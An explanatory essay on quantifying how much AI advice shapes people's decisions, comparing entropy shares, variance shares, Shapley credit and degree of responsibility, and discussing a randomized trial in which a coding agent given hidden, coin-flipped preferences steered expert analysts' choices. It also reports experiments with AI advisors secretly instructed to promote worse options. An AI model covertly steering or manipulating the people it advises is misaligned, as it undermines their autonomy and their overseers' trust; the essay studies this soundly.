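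Two groups can follow advice equally often and still differ greatly in sensitivity. Suppose other doctors also switched in 57 of 80 disagreements, but accepted 55 of the 60 right suggestions and only 2 of the 20 wrong ones. Their switch rate would be the same 71%, but their sensitivity would be 82 points instead of 15. Sensitivity therefore distinguishes learning from deference, which the weight of advice couldn't do.

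In the eardrum study, participants ended up right in 51% of cases when the AI corrected a wrong first answer, and ended up wrong in 54% of cases when it gave a wrong answer after their first answer had been right. They seem to have been about as likely to accept bad corrections as good ones, and to have gained from the AI mainly because it was usually right. But the wrong advice came with harder images, where people had less evidence of their own to weigh against it. A fair test would randomly choose which images got wrong advice.

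Low sensitivity doesn't always mean that a person has stopped thinking. The patient who can't recognize the seven cases in which she is right and her doctor is wrong would score zero if she always followed him, but Zagzebski would still regard her trust as good self-government. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that deferring can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at something they can't check. They see a threat to autonomy when someone follows an aid that she has judged to be wrong, or could judge to be wrong from evidence she has seen. She may then be acting on beliefs that she could easily recognize as inconsistent. They also worry that a workplace encouraging too much trust in automation may leave people unable to see themselves as entitled to decide.

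High sensitivity is better evidence, but mainly of competence. It would count as evidence of a person's autonomy under theories that require competence or self-trust. It would establish little under Christman's theory, because the employee whose colleagues changed his priorities could still catch every mistake in their salary figures.

### Choices without a right answer

All these calculations require a right answer, and Dana's choice doesn't have one. Raees and Papangelis note that most research on reliance uses classification tasks, while generative AI's output often has no fixed standard of correctness.

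Researchers could instead count advice as right when it recommends what the person's own values favor. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built advisors on this basis for 121 people. Each participant filled in a values questionnaire, then read three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. Two values conflicted in each dilemma, and the researchers treated the option linked to the participant's higher-scoring value as the one that person favored.

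| What the advisor recommended | Reasons it gave | How often participants chose it as the one to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The favored option | From the participant's higher-scoring value | 31% |
| The favored option | From the competing value | 29% |
| The other option | From the participant's higher-scoring value | 40% |

People most often chose the advisor that argued from their own values for the option they supposedly didn't favor. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice partly to consider alternatives. If so, scoring advisors by how often they recommend the favored option would give a low score to the advisor people most want to consult. However, the experiment measured only which advisor people chose, not whether they would have followed its advice. The preference also weakened when participants chose advisors for new tasks without first seeing any replies.

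The dilemmas also show why a person's values can't easily replace an answer key. A participant who values caring for others above achievement might have to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. An advisor could use that value to argue that she should go, because being there matters to her friend, or that she should stay home, because she will be a better friend if she doesn't overextend herself. If both arguments are reasonable, her values don't make either recommendation wrong, so following one can't count as overreliance.

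An investigator could still test whether Dana checked the facts behind her decision. If she agreed to such tests beforehand, the assistant might at some point overstate the salary by 10%, while the offer letter gave the correct figure. If she noticed the error, she was probably checking what the assistant told her. But even if she checked every figure, she could still have got the idea that a higher salary was worth moving for from the assistant.

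## Dividing a joint decision into human and machine shares

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give a formula for the human share of an outcome that a person and a machine produce together. It measures what they call causal responsibility, which they separate from a person's assigned duties and from legal and moral responsibility. The formula needs only a record of what the machine supplied and what happened next, so it can be used even when there is no right answer. Douer and Meyer apply it to autonomous weapons. Governments promise to keep a human involved whenever such weapons use lethal force, but engineers had no model for calculating how much that human contributes.

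### A share built from uncertainty

The formula uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a result is before anyone learns it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0, because everyone knows how it will land. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, its entropy lies in between. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add the products and reverse the sign:

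−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing when someone already knows another. Douer and Meyer define the human share as

human share = (entropy of the outcome, given everything the automation supplied) / (entropy of the outcome)

where "everything" covers the data the machine collected, its analysis and its recommendation.

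Suppose a man asks an assistant about many yes-or-no decisions. It says yes half the time, and he follows it 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives. Taken alone, each of his decisions is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knew the assistant's answer could predict each decision with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. His share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the total, or 0.47. Douer and Meyer present this measure as a way to divide causal responsibility between humans and machines, so the assistant's share would be the other 0.53.

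A man who follows nine recommendations in ten has a share of 0.47, which may seem high. His share would be 0.81 if he followed 75% of them and 0.08 if he followed 99%. If he followed half, it would be 1, because the advice would not help predict what he did. Someone who followed only 10% of the recommendations would also have a share of 0.47. Someone who always did the opposite would have a share of 0, which makes sense for a measure of influence because reversing the advice would reverse all of that person's decisions.

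### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer can also calculate the human share in advance, from the abilities of the human and the machine. They treat each as a detector that receives an imperfect sign of, for example, whether an object is a real target. They assume that the human is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and combines the two signs in the best possible way. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human share falls below 20%. The share is higher when the machine's designers and its user have different priorities. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the human and the machine use very different thresholds for calling something a target.

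Real people may not behave like this, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated shares with what students did in a simulated factory. Participants judged whether items were defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed a classification system's verdict.

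In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with two systems, one right about 69% of the time and the other about 87%. Half of the students saw rectangles on which they could match only the weaker system without help, and the other half saw rectangles clear enough for them to match the better one. In the second experiment, 30 students saw the harder rectangles and worked with two sensitive systems. One was set to let almost no defective items through, so it also flagged 65% of the intact ones.

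| Student's own accuracy | System | Calculated human share | Observed human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Set to let almost no defect through | 73% | 85% |

The two columns of shares have a correlation of 0.98 despite a large gap between them. Where a rational person's share would have been 12%, the students' share was more than 40%. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the accurate system too often, so the extra 34 percentage points in their share consisted largely of mistakes. In the first experiment, these students distinguished defective items less well with the system's help than the system did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow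 the colored square.

The experiments support the model as a predictor of how people behave, but they don't test whether the formula measures causation, because Douer and Meyer computed the observed shares by applying the same formula to the students' clicks.

The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the six conditions, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed shares. But further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good students thought the system was than on what they had contributed.

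Other studies also give reasons not to use such feelings in place of a causal measure. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described two-member bank teams that had made a mistake, leaving it unclear which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person doing the same task.

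Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked participants about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. When the user had also told the AI to hack the accounts, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Both pairs add up to well over 100, so people seem able to judge which party was more of a cause without dividing a fixed total between them.

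### Agreement without influence

The formula's main weakness is that it measures association. Douer and Meyer relate it to an older statistic, Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. When there is only one recommendation and one decision, the machine's share equals that coefficient.

Suppose half of all job offers are good, and a woman and her AI assistant each judge 95% of offers correctly, with independent errors. She never reads the assistant's advice. They agree on 90.5% of offers (0.95² + 0.05²), which gives her a share of 0.45. That is slightly less than the share of the man who follows 90% of his assistant's advice, even though switching off her assistant would change none of her decisions. If she and the assistant were both always right, her share would be 0.

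The factory experiment has this problem too. A student with the clearer rectangles who never looked at the accurate system would have agreed with it on about 77% of items, because both would usually have been right. The formula would have put the system's share of that student's decisions at a little under 80%, even though the system had no influence on them.

Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure the human's *unique* contribution. On that reading, the woman's 0.45 is what her judgment adds to what the assistant's answer already reveals. This measure is useful to an engineer deciding whether a warning system needs a human operator. But the other 0.55 is then the overlap between her judgment and the assistant's, and possibly none of it is due to the assistant's influence. Randomly assigning the advice, as a trial in 2026 did, would remove the overlap.

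It would not help with a person who decides by clear criteria of her own. A woman might accept every job that pays above a certain amount and is within an hour of her parents' home. Her assistant looks up the salary and the distance, reports both accurately and recommends nothing. These two facts predict all her decisions, so her share is 0. A man who ignored the same facts and tossed a coin over every offer would have a share of 1.

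According to Douer and Meyer, a share of 0 means that the human added nothing of significance. That is true of an operator they describe, who sits in an isolated room and, whenever a light goes on, presses a button that authorizes a weapon to fire. But it isn't true of the woman, because someone with other priorities would have chosen different jobs on the same facts. She scores 0 because she applies her own standards so consistently, and most theories of autonomy would count her as governing herself.

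The formula also treats the human and the machine as the only parts of the system, so whatever the machine doesn't explain counts as human. In Dana's case, the human share would include the effects of her savings and her friend's advice, so a high human share would not show that she had decided for herself.

Douer and Meyer also state that their model ignores time, including how long a decision takes, and assumes stationarity, meaning that the pattern of decisions stays the same throughout the record. Learning and fatigue break this assumption, and so would a gradual slide into dependence on one assistant, which the proposed marker is supposed to detect. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times, but each calculation would need enough similar decisions to estimate the probabilities, and people seldom decide whether to move to another city that many times.

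*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers a different measure for a single past event. It compares three probability estimates: one from the machine's information alone, one from the person's alone, and one that combines the two correctly. The closer the combined estimate is to the machine's, the smaller the human share. In the paper's example, an alarm implies a 72% chance of a real signal, the operator's own observation implies 1%, and the two together imply 8%, which gives a human share of 79%.

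The human share under the newer measure is 50% if the machine's information and the person's own lead to the same estimate. Perfect agreement over a long run of decisions would give the person a share of 0 under the original formula. Neither number depends on whether the machine changed the decision. The newer measure also assumes that the person combined the information rationally, so two operators with the same information get the same share even if one followed the alarm without thinking.

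### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

Some causes can't be divided into shares, even by someone who knows exactly how they work. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in 1974 in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), while criticizing attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from heredity and how much from environment. He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would not show who contributed more. Lewontin thinks it makes even less sense to divide a person's height into inches from genes and inches from environment.

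In a 1988 paper, *Apportioning Causal Responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober contrasted forces in physics with causes that have no effect without each other. If gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, a physicist can say how much each contributes to its acceleration, because each would produce its part without the other and the parts add up. A plant's height can't be divided this way between seed and soil, since neither would produce any height alone.

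Dana's decision is like the plant example. Leaving out her friend for the moment, we can suppose she accepts the job only if the assistant says yes *and* she has savings. If either is missing, she refuses, so each makes the whole difference between accepting and refusing. No further fact about Dana would show that the split was really 60% to 40%.

Lewontin describes how scientists have tried to get around this by dividing up the variation across a population instead. The same can be done for Dana by imagining a large group of people who all decide exactly as she does. Let *p* be the fraction of them who hear a yes and *q* the fraction with savings, and suppose that the two are unrelated. The assistant's share of the variation in their decisions is then

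*q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)

and swapping *p* and *q* gives the share for savings. The rest belongs to the combination of the two. The table shows five such groups, with the human share from Douer and Meyer's formula for comparison.

| Who hears a yes | Who has savings | Assistant's share | Savings' share | Share of the combination | ResQu human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
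| Half | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% | 24% |
| Half | Half | 33% | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| 90% | Half | 9% | 82% | 9% | 91% |
| Everyone | Half | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The assistant's share ranges from all to none across the groups, and the human share is the rest, although everyone follows the same rule. A study of wealthy job-seekers would find that the assistant dominated their decisions, while a study of poorer ones with an encouraging assistant would find that it hardly mattered, even though someone exactly like Dana could take part in either.

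Lewontin also warns against using such shares to predict what an intervention would do. A trait that is 100% heritable in a population can still change completely after a simple change in the environment. In the last row of the table, the assistant has a share of zero, but if it started saying no, everyone would refuse. Removing one source of variation can also increase the total variance. When half the people hear a yes and half have savings, a quarter accept, and the variance of their decisions is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If everyone had savings, half would accept, and the variance would rise to 0.25.

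Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, accepts Lewontin's conclusion but objects that his examples confuse statistical effects with measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to identify the factors from the effects. The table makes this look easy because it names the factors in advance. In practice, a researcher might find only that users of one assistant accept more jobs than users of another, and would still have to work out whether the assistant's verdicts, tone or choice of vacancies caused the difference.

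Lewontin allows one exception, when causes add up so that a change in one has the same effect whatever the level of the other. An analysis of variation can then reveal how the causes work. Dana's *readiness* might be additive in this way, with each extra point from the assistant adding half a point regardless of her savings. Her decision would not be additive, because she accepts only if her readiness exceeds some level. Most decisions that matter for autonomy are choices between options, so the exception probably covers few of them.

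### Equal treatment for every factor

Adopting a rule for dividing credit is one way to stop the shares from depending on the group. The best-known rule, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides what a group of partners earns together. If the partners join one at a time, each adds some amount to the total on arrival. The rule credits each partner with the average of that amount over every possible order of arrival.

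For Dana, the "partners" are the assistant's yes and her savings. If the yes comes first, she still refuses until the savings are added, so the savings get all the credit. If the savings come first, the yes gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each half the credit, and this split would be the same in all five groups in the table.

The rule achieves this by assumption. It requires the shares to add up to the whole, gives nothing to a factor that never changes the outcome, and gives interchangeable factors equal shares. These assumptions are sensible for partners who must agree on how to divide money, but Dana's decision doesn't have to be divided. The assistant gets half because of the equal-shares assumption, so the result isn't evidence that it made half the decision.

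Averaging over every order also ignores the order in which things happened. Dana had her savings long before she asked the assistant, so using the actual order would give the assistant all the credit. If she had asked first and then inherited the money, the savings would get all the credit.

Listing more factors also changes the assistant's share. Dana also needed the employer's offer, a work permit, somewhere to live and good enough health. If the list had ten conditions, all ten necessary for her to accept, an equal split would reduce the assistant's share from 50% to 10%, although reversing its advice would still have reversed her decision.

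Even with an agreed list, the shares would be hard to connect with autonomy. Savings give Dana an option, while advice affects what she thinks of it, so a larger share for savings doesn't mean that her motives are more her own. Her judgment appears in the rule that turns the assistant's yes and some savings into an acceptance, not on the list. The Shapley shares are one half each whether Dana follows that rule because experience has taught her that the assistant judges jobs well or because she no longer feels able to disagree with it.

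### Counting the changes needed

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern don't require shares to add up. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused it. They therefore ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given factor. If the smallest number is *k*, the factor's degree of responsibility is

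1/(*k* + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice became critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter is critical and has a degree of 1. A factor that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

When Dana's decision requires both a yes from the assistant and savings, it depends on each of them without anything else having to change. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1. Unlike shares, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, and here they add up to 2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) states that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all".

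Now suppose Dana has savings, the assistant and the friend both argue for the job, and either would have been enough to persuade her. Reversing the assistant's advice alone would not change her decision. If the friend had changed his mind, the assistant would have become critical, so *k* is 1 and the assistant's degree is 1/2. The friend's degree is also 1/2.

Shapley's rule also gives the assistant one half here, because whichever of the assistant and the friend speaks first gets all the credit. The assistant had the same share when Dana needed both a yes and savings, even though its advice is no longer decisive. Counting the savings as a third factor lowers its share to one sixth, because the assistant adds something only if the savings are already there and the friend hasn't yet spoken, which is true in one of the six possible orders.

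| What Dana's acceptance requires | Would reversing the assistant's advice alone reverse it? | Assistant's Shapley share | Assistant's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's yes and savings | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| The assistant's yes, savings and eight other conditions | Yes | 1/10 | 1 |
| A yes from either the assistant or the friend | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Savings, and a yes from either the assistant or the friend | No | 1/6 | 1/2 |

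Degree of responsibility does better in these cases. It is 1 whenever the advice is decisive, however many other conditions were also necessary. Douer and Meyer rejected it for their own purpose because it is deterministic and applies only to a known set of actions with a known outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over future events. They also point out that humans and machines usually depend on each other's work and are seldom complete substitutes. The first objection matters less to an investigator looking back at Dana's decision, since the outcome is known.

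Such an investigator would rarely know whether the friend could have persuaded Dana alone. Chockler and Halpern deal with uncertainty by averaging the degree over the possibilities. If there is a 60% chance that the friend would have been enough, the assistant's expected degree is

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

This figure depends heavily on the 60%, and Dana's one decision provides no way to check it.

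The result also depends on how the investigator describes the case. Chockler and Halpern use a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model records only who threw, each is a cause with a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's degree is 1 if the model allows for Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if it rules that out because his aim is perfect.

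Dana's friend is in Billy's position if he stayed quiet only because the assistant had already made the case. The friend's degree is then 0. The assistant's is 1 if the investigator is allowed to imagine both of them staying silent, and 1/2 if the friend would certainly have spoken up. Chockler and Halpern can represent either view, but their formula includes no rule for choosing which situations are reasonable to consider.

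They also don't account for moral questions, including what anyone intended, so a low degree of responsibility doesn't prove autonomy. If the deferential wife's mother would have pressed her to move if her husband hadn't, the husband's degree of responsibility might fall to 1/2, even though the wife would be no freer.

Still, unlike a percentage of the causes, the number measures redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to test whether a machine can keep working when its parts fail. A part with a degree of 1 is critical, while a degree of 1/3 means that the system would still work if any two parts failed. For advice, a low degree means that other sources would have led the person to the same choice without the assistant. A degree that stays at 1 across most of her important decisions would mean that no other source she consulted could make up for the assistant's errors, which is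 a reason for concern under theories that focus on a person's options or on unchecked power.

This use requires the other sources to be independent of the assistant. If Dana's friend favored the job only because he had asked the same assistant, reversing the assistant's answer would also have reversed his, and the assistant's degree of responsibility would be 1 instead of 1/2.

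## An experiment that assigned an AI's preferences by coin flip

An experimenter can separate influence from agreement by choosing at random what the advisor recommends. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial that did this with professional data analysts and an AI coding agent, which writes and runs code as well as giving advice. The three researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the agent, or in its fellowship program.

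According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The trial tested that assumption on decisions with more than one reasonable answer.

### The task

凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the fullest description of the task. Fifty analysts worked with the agent, Claude Code. All had passed a test on causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

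Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service for its members, about 40% of whom had signed up. The board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4%, and otherwise to end it. The board hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Each analyst had to estimate the effect from the cooperative's records and make a recommendation, which meant settling four questions on the way:

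- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs
- whether to compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed over the same period (a method known as difference-in-differences), or to compare the farms' levels and adjust for other differences between them
- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

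A competent analyst could defend either answer to each question. The fifth decision was whether to recommend rolling the service out or discontinuing it, though analysts could also propose a one-year trial as a compromise.

For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to treat this preference as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point, and make the best honest case for it. It was not to falsify data or hide unfavorable results, and it could change its mind if the data clearly contradicted the preference. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

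### What the coin flip rules out

In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so analysts who happened to share its views would usually have agreed with it anyway. Suppose 90% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without help.

When a coin flip decides what the agent favors, analysts who ignore the agent will match its preference only half the time on average. Suppose 90% of analysts already prefer yield per hectare. Then 90% match the agent when it favors yield per hectare and 10% match when it favors the alternative, which averages to 50%. The average would be the same if 60% or 99% of analysts preferred yield per hectare. Apart from chance, any agreement above 50% must therefore be due to the agent's preference.

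The design is close to the clean intervention that Woodward and Hitchcock describe. The coin flip is unrelated to the analyst's training or opinions, and it doesn't change the data or the client. It doesn't quite fix the advice, because the agent could abandon its assigned preference, so the trial measures the effect of *giving* the agent a preference. That effect includes all the preference's consequences, such as the agent's arguments and perhaps the convenience of accepting an option the agent was ready to code.

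The trial also doesn't need the first estimate and numerical scale that the weight of advice requires, or the correct answer that the measures of overreliance require.

### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report a flip rate, which is how much more often people choose an option when the advisor favors it than when it favors the alternative:

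flip rate = P(chooses A, if the agent favors A) − P(chooses A, if the agent favors B)

If the agent favors each option equally often, the flip rate is twice the agreement rate minus 100%. An agreement rate of 86% therefore corresponds to the reported flip rate of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The table applies the same conversion to each decision.

| Decision | Agreement with the agent | Approximate flip rate |
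|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| Weight of each farm | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | 81% | 62 points |

For comparison, the chatbots that promoted one of two index funds in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues produced a difference of roughly 50 points.

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change.

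In 38 cases, though, the analyst had already taken a side. Analysts abandoned their side 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, a difference Herdağdelen and colleagues put at 53 points. People who state a view early may differ from those who don't, but the comparison is fair because the coin flip still determined which of them the agent would oppose. The cases where the agent agreed also provide the control group that the eardrum study lacked, since they show how often people changed their minds without being contradicted.

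One of these analysts spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before using the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice at two of the four points. The analyst agreed to use the agent's recommendation in a one-line reply.

Analysts with more experience, more education or less trust in AI were not reliably less affected, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But with only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between these groups.

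### How early choices settled the recommendation

The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. Of the analysts whose agent favored rolling out the service, 54% recommended a rollout, compared with 36% of those whose agent favored discontinuing it. The registered estimate of the effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to twice that size.

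The agent's preferences on the four *earlier* decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so knowing the four coin flips cut the errors by a little over half, from 39% to 18%. Someone who looked only at the last step might miss this and conclude that the analysts had kept control of the decision that mattered.

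This was possible because each analytical choice could move the estimated effect by several percentage points, while the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. Suppose the middle estimate is 3.5%, and at each of the four steps one option adds a point and the other subtracts one. An analyst whom the agent steers upwards three times and downwards once gets 5.5%, well above the threshold. If the agent then argues for discontinuing the service, its advice contradicts the number she has just calculated. She can reject that advice, feel that she has judged independently, and still make the recommendation that the earlier coin flips led her to.

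In this example, there are sixteen equally likely combinations of upward and downward preferences. If the analyst follows the agent throughout, the steps cancel out in six of them and leave the estimate at 3.5%, while the other ten lead to an estimate of 1.5% or less, or 5.5% or more. The agent's advice about the recommendation would matter most for analysts whose estimate stays at 3.5%.

The researchers also tested whether the agent's final preference could lead people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. They estimated that it raised the chance of this by 23 points, but the p-value was 0.110, so the result is inconclusive.

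The 82% figure is tentative. Herdağdelen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and with sixteen combinations and at most 50 recommendations, chance could have improved the fit. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger, because the coin flips clearly changed the analytical choices and those choices changed the estimate.

The last piece of advice can therefore be a small part of an advisor's total influence. If Dana's assistant had persuaded her early on to compare jobs by salary instead of free time, reversing its final rating might not have changed her decision. To measure the assistant's causal share, an investigator would need to reverse everything it had contributed, including that early suggestion.

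The trial wasn't designed to measure such a combined push, because a separate coin flip set each of the five preferences and they usually pointed in different directions. We would expect only about three of the 50 analysts to have had an agent whose preferences all favored the same policy. An ordinary agent with stable preferences would push every analyst the same way. The researchers warn that teams using the same model could then reach a false consensus, in which several analysts seem to confirm one another's conclusions but have all followed the same advisor.

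### What 72 points means

The flip rate is an average, but it also limits how many decisions the advice could have determined. Each decision must fall into one of four groups, according to what the analyst would have done under each result of the coin flip:

- she would have followed the agent either way
- she would have chosen option A either way
- she would have chosen option B either way
- she would have gone against the agent either way.

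The second and third groups choose the same option whatever the agent favors, so they add nothing to the flip rate. The first group raises it and the fourth lowers it. If *f* is the fraction of decisions in the first group and *c* the fraction in the fourth, then

*f* − *c* = 0.72

If nobody goes against the agent out of contrariness, *c* is zero and the advice was decisive in 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice anyway, and the coin matched that choice about half the time, or in about 14% of all decisions. The 72% and the 14% add up to the 86% agreement rate, so about one agreement in six was a coincidence.

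Without that assumption, *f* can be higher. Analysts went against the agent in 14% of decisions, so *c* is at most 0.14 and *f* is at most 0.86. This means that in 72% to 86% of decisions, the analyst followed the advice and would also have followed the opposite advice.

Reversing the advice would also have reversed the decisions that analysts made out of contrariness. If the advice counts as decisive in those cases too, the upper limit is 100%, but the true share would reach it only if every disagreement came from contrariness rather than the analyst's own opinion. That is hard to believe, especially since analysts abandoned their view only 6% of the time when the agent supported it.

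These figures compare the agent's advice with the *opposite* advice. Comparing it with no advice gives a smaller number. Suppose an analyst follows the agent whichever option it favors, but would have chosen yield per hectare on her own. Half the time, the coin makes the agent favor that option, so she makes the same choice she would have made without it. If the remaining analysts would also have chosen the same option without the agent, its advice changed about 36% of the decisions compared with no advice. "The AI determined 72% of the decisions" and "the AI changed 36% of the decisions" can therefore both describe this trial.

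The choice of baseline also affects comparisons with other experiments. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about ordinary matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some advisors had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 in emotional ones. These advisors pushed in only one direction, so the 38 is more comparable to the analysts' 36 than to their 72. The tasks differed too much to say which advisors were more influential, but the result suggests that large effects aren't confined to technical questions on which people have no settled view.

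The trial also cannot show which decisions the agent determined, because each analyst made each choice only once, with one result of the coin flip. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched all four of its preferences one time in sixteen.

### Four shares from the same decisions

The flip rate is one way to turn these results into a share. To compare it with the others, we can assume that the agent favors each option half the time and that analysts follow it 86% of the time whichever option it favors.

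To calculate the share of variance explained by the agent's preference, we count option A as 1 and option B as 0. Half of all choices are A, so their variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The agent's preference moves the chance of choosing A to either 0.86 or 0.14, each 0.36 away from the average. It therefore explains a variance of 0.36² = 0.13, or 52% of the total. This share equals the square of the flip rate (0.72² = 0.52).

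Under Douer and Meyer's entropy formula, a choice has 1 bit of uncertainty before we know what the agent favored and 0.58 bits afterwards, so the human's share is 58% and the agent's is 42%.

The first column of results in the table shows these figures. The second repeats the calculations for a flip rate of 17 points, like the one for the final recommendation. The third uses a flip rate of 72 points again, but with an agent that favors option A 91% of the time, as an agent with stable preferences of its own might.

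| Measure | Flip rate of 72, each option favored equally | Flip rate of 17, each option favored equally | Flip rate of 72, one option favored 91% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 86% | 59% | 86% |
| Flip rate | 72 points | 17 points | 72 points |
| Share of variance | 52% | 3% | 26% |
| Agent's share by the entropy formula | 42% | 2% | 20% |

A critic of AI could correctly report the first column as 86%, and the AI's maker could just as correctly report it as 42%. If the marker defined dominance as any share above one half, the agent would dominate by three of the four measures.

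The second column shows how the last two measures shrink small effects. Advice that determines about one choice in six accounts for only 3% of the variance, even though an effect of that size sounds significant, especially if the choices are about surgery or marriage.

In the third column, people respond to the advice the same way as in the first, but the variance and entropy shares are half as large because the agent's advice varies less. The flip rate doesn't have this problem, and it is easy to interpret as a count of decisions. It is probably the best of the four measures for judging whether an advisor dominates, but it requires someone to vary the advice, which nobody does in ordinary use.

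Researchers therefore tend to rely on reading transcripts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. It credited users with about 70% of planning decisions, including which approach to take, and about 20% of decisions on how to carry out the work. The trial's four analytical choices look like planning decisions. An analyst who heard the agent's argument and then told it to use difference-in-differences might well be credited with that choice, even if a coin flip had determined it. The 70% describes who appears to make the decisions, which may be useful to know, but it isn't comparable to the trial's 72 points.

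### Persuasion or deference

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to see their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately. In their explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

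Analysts' confidence didn't indicate how much the agent had influenced them, either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation), analysts who had followed all the agent's analytical preferences averaged 71, while those who had departed from at least one averaged 73.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, takes this to suggest that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence. That seems right, but the 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may appear. Someone asked why she chose a statistical method would normally give the reasons for the method, not the name of whoever suggested it. A doctor explaining a prescription doesn't usually mention the lecture where she learned about the drug. The analysts also rated their ownership of the recommendation, on which the agent had only a small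 direct effect. An analyst would have had to trace her estimate back through four earlier choices to see how much it depended on the agent.

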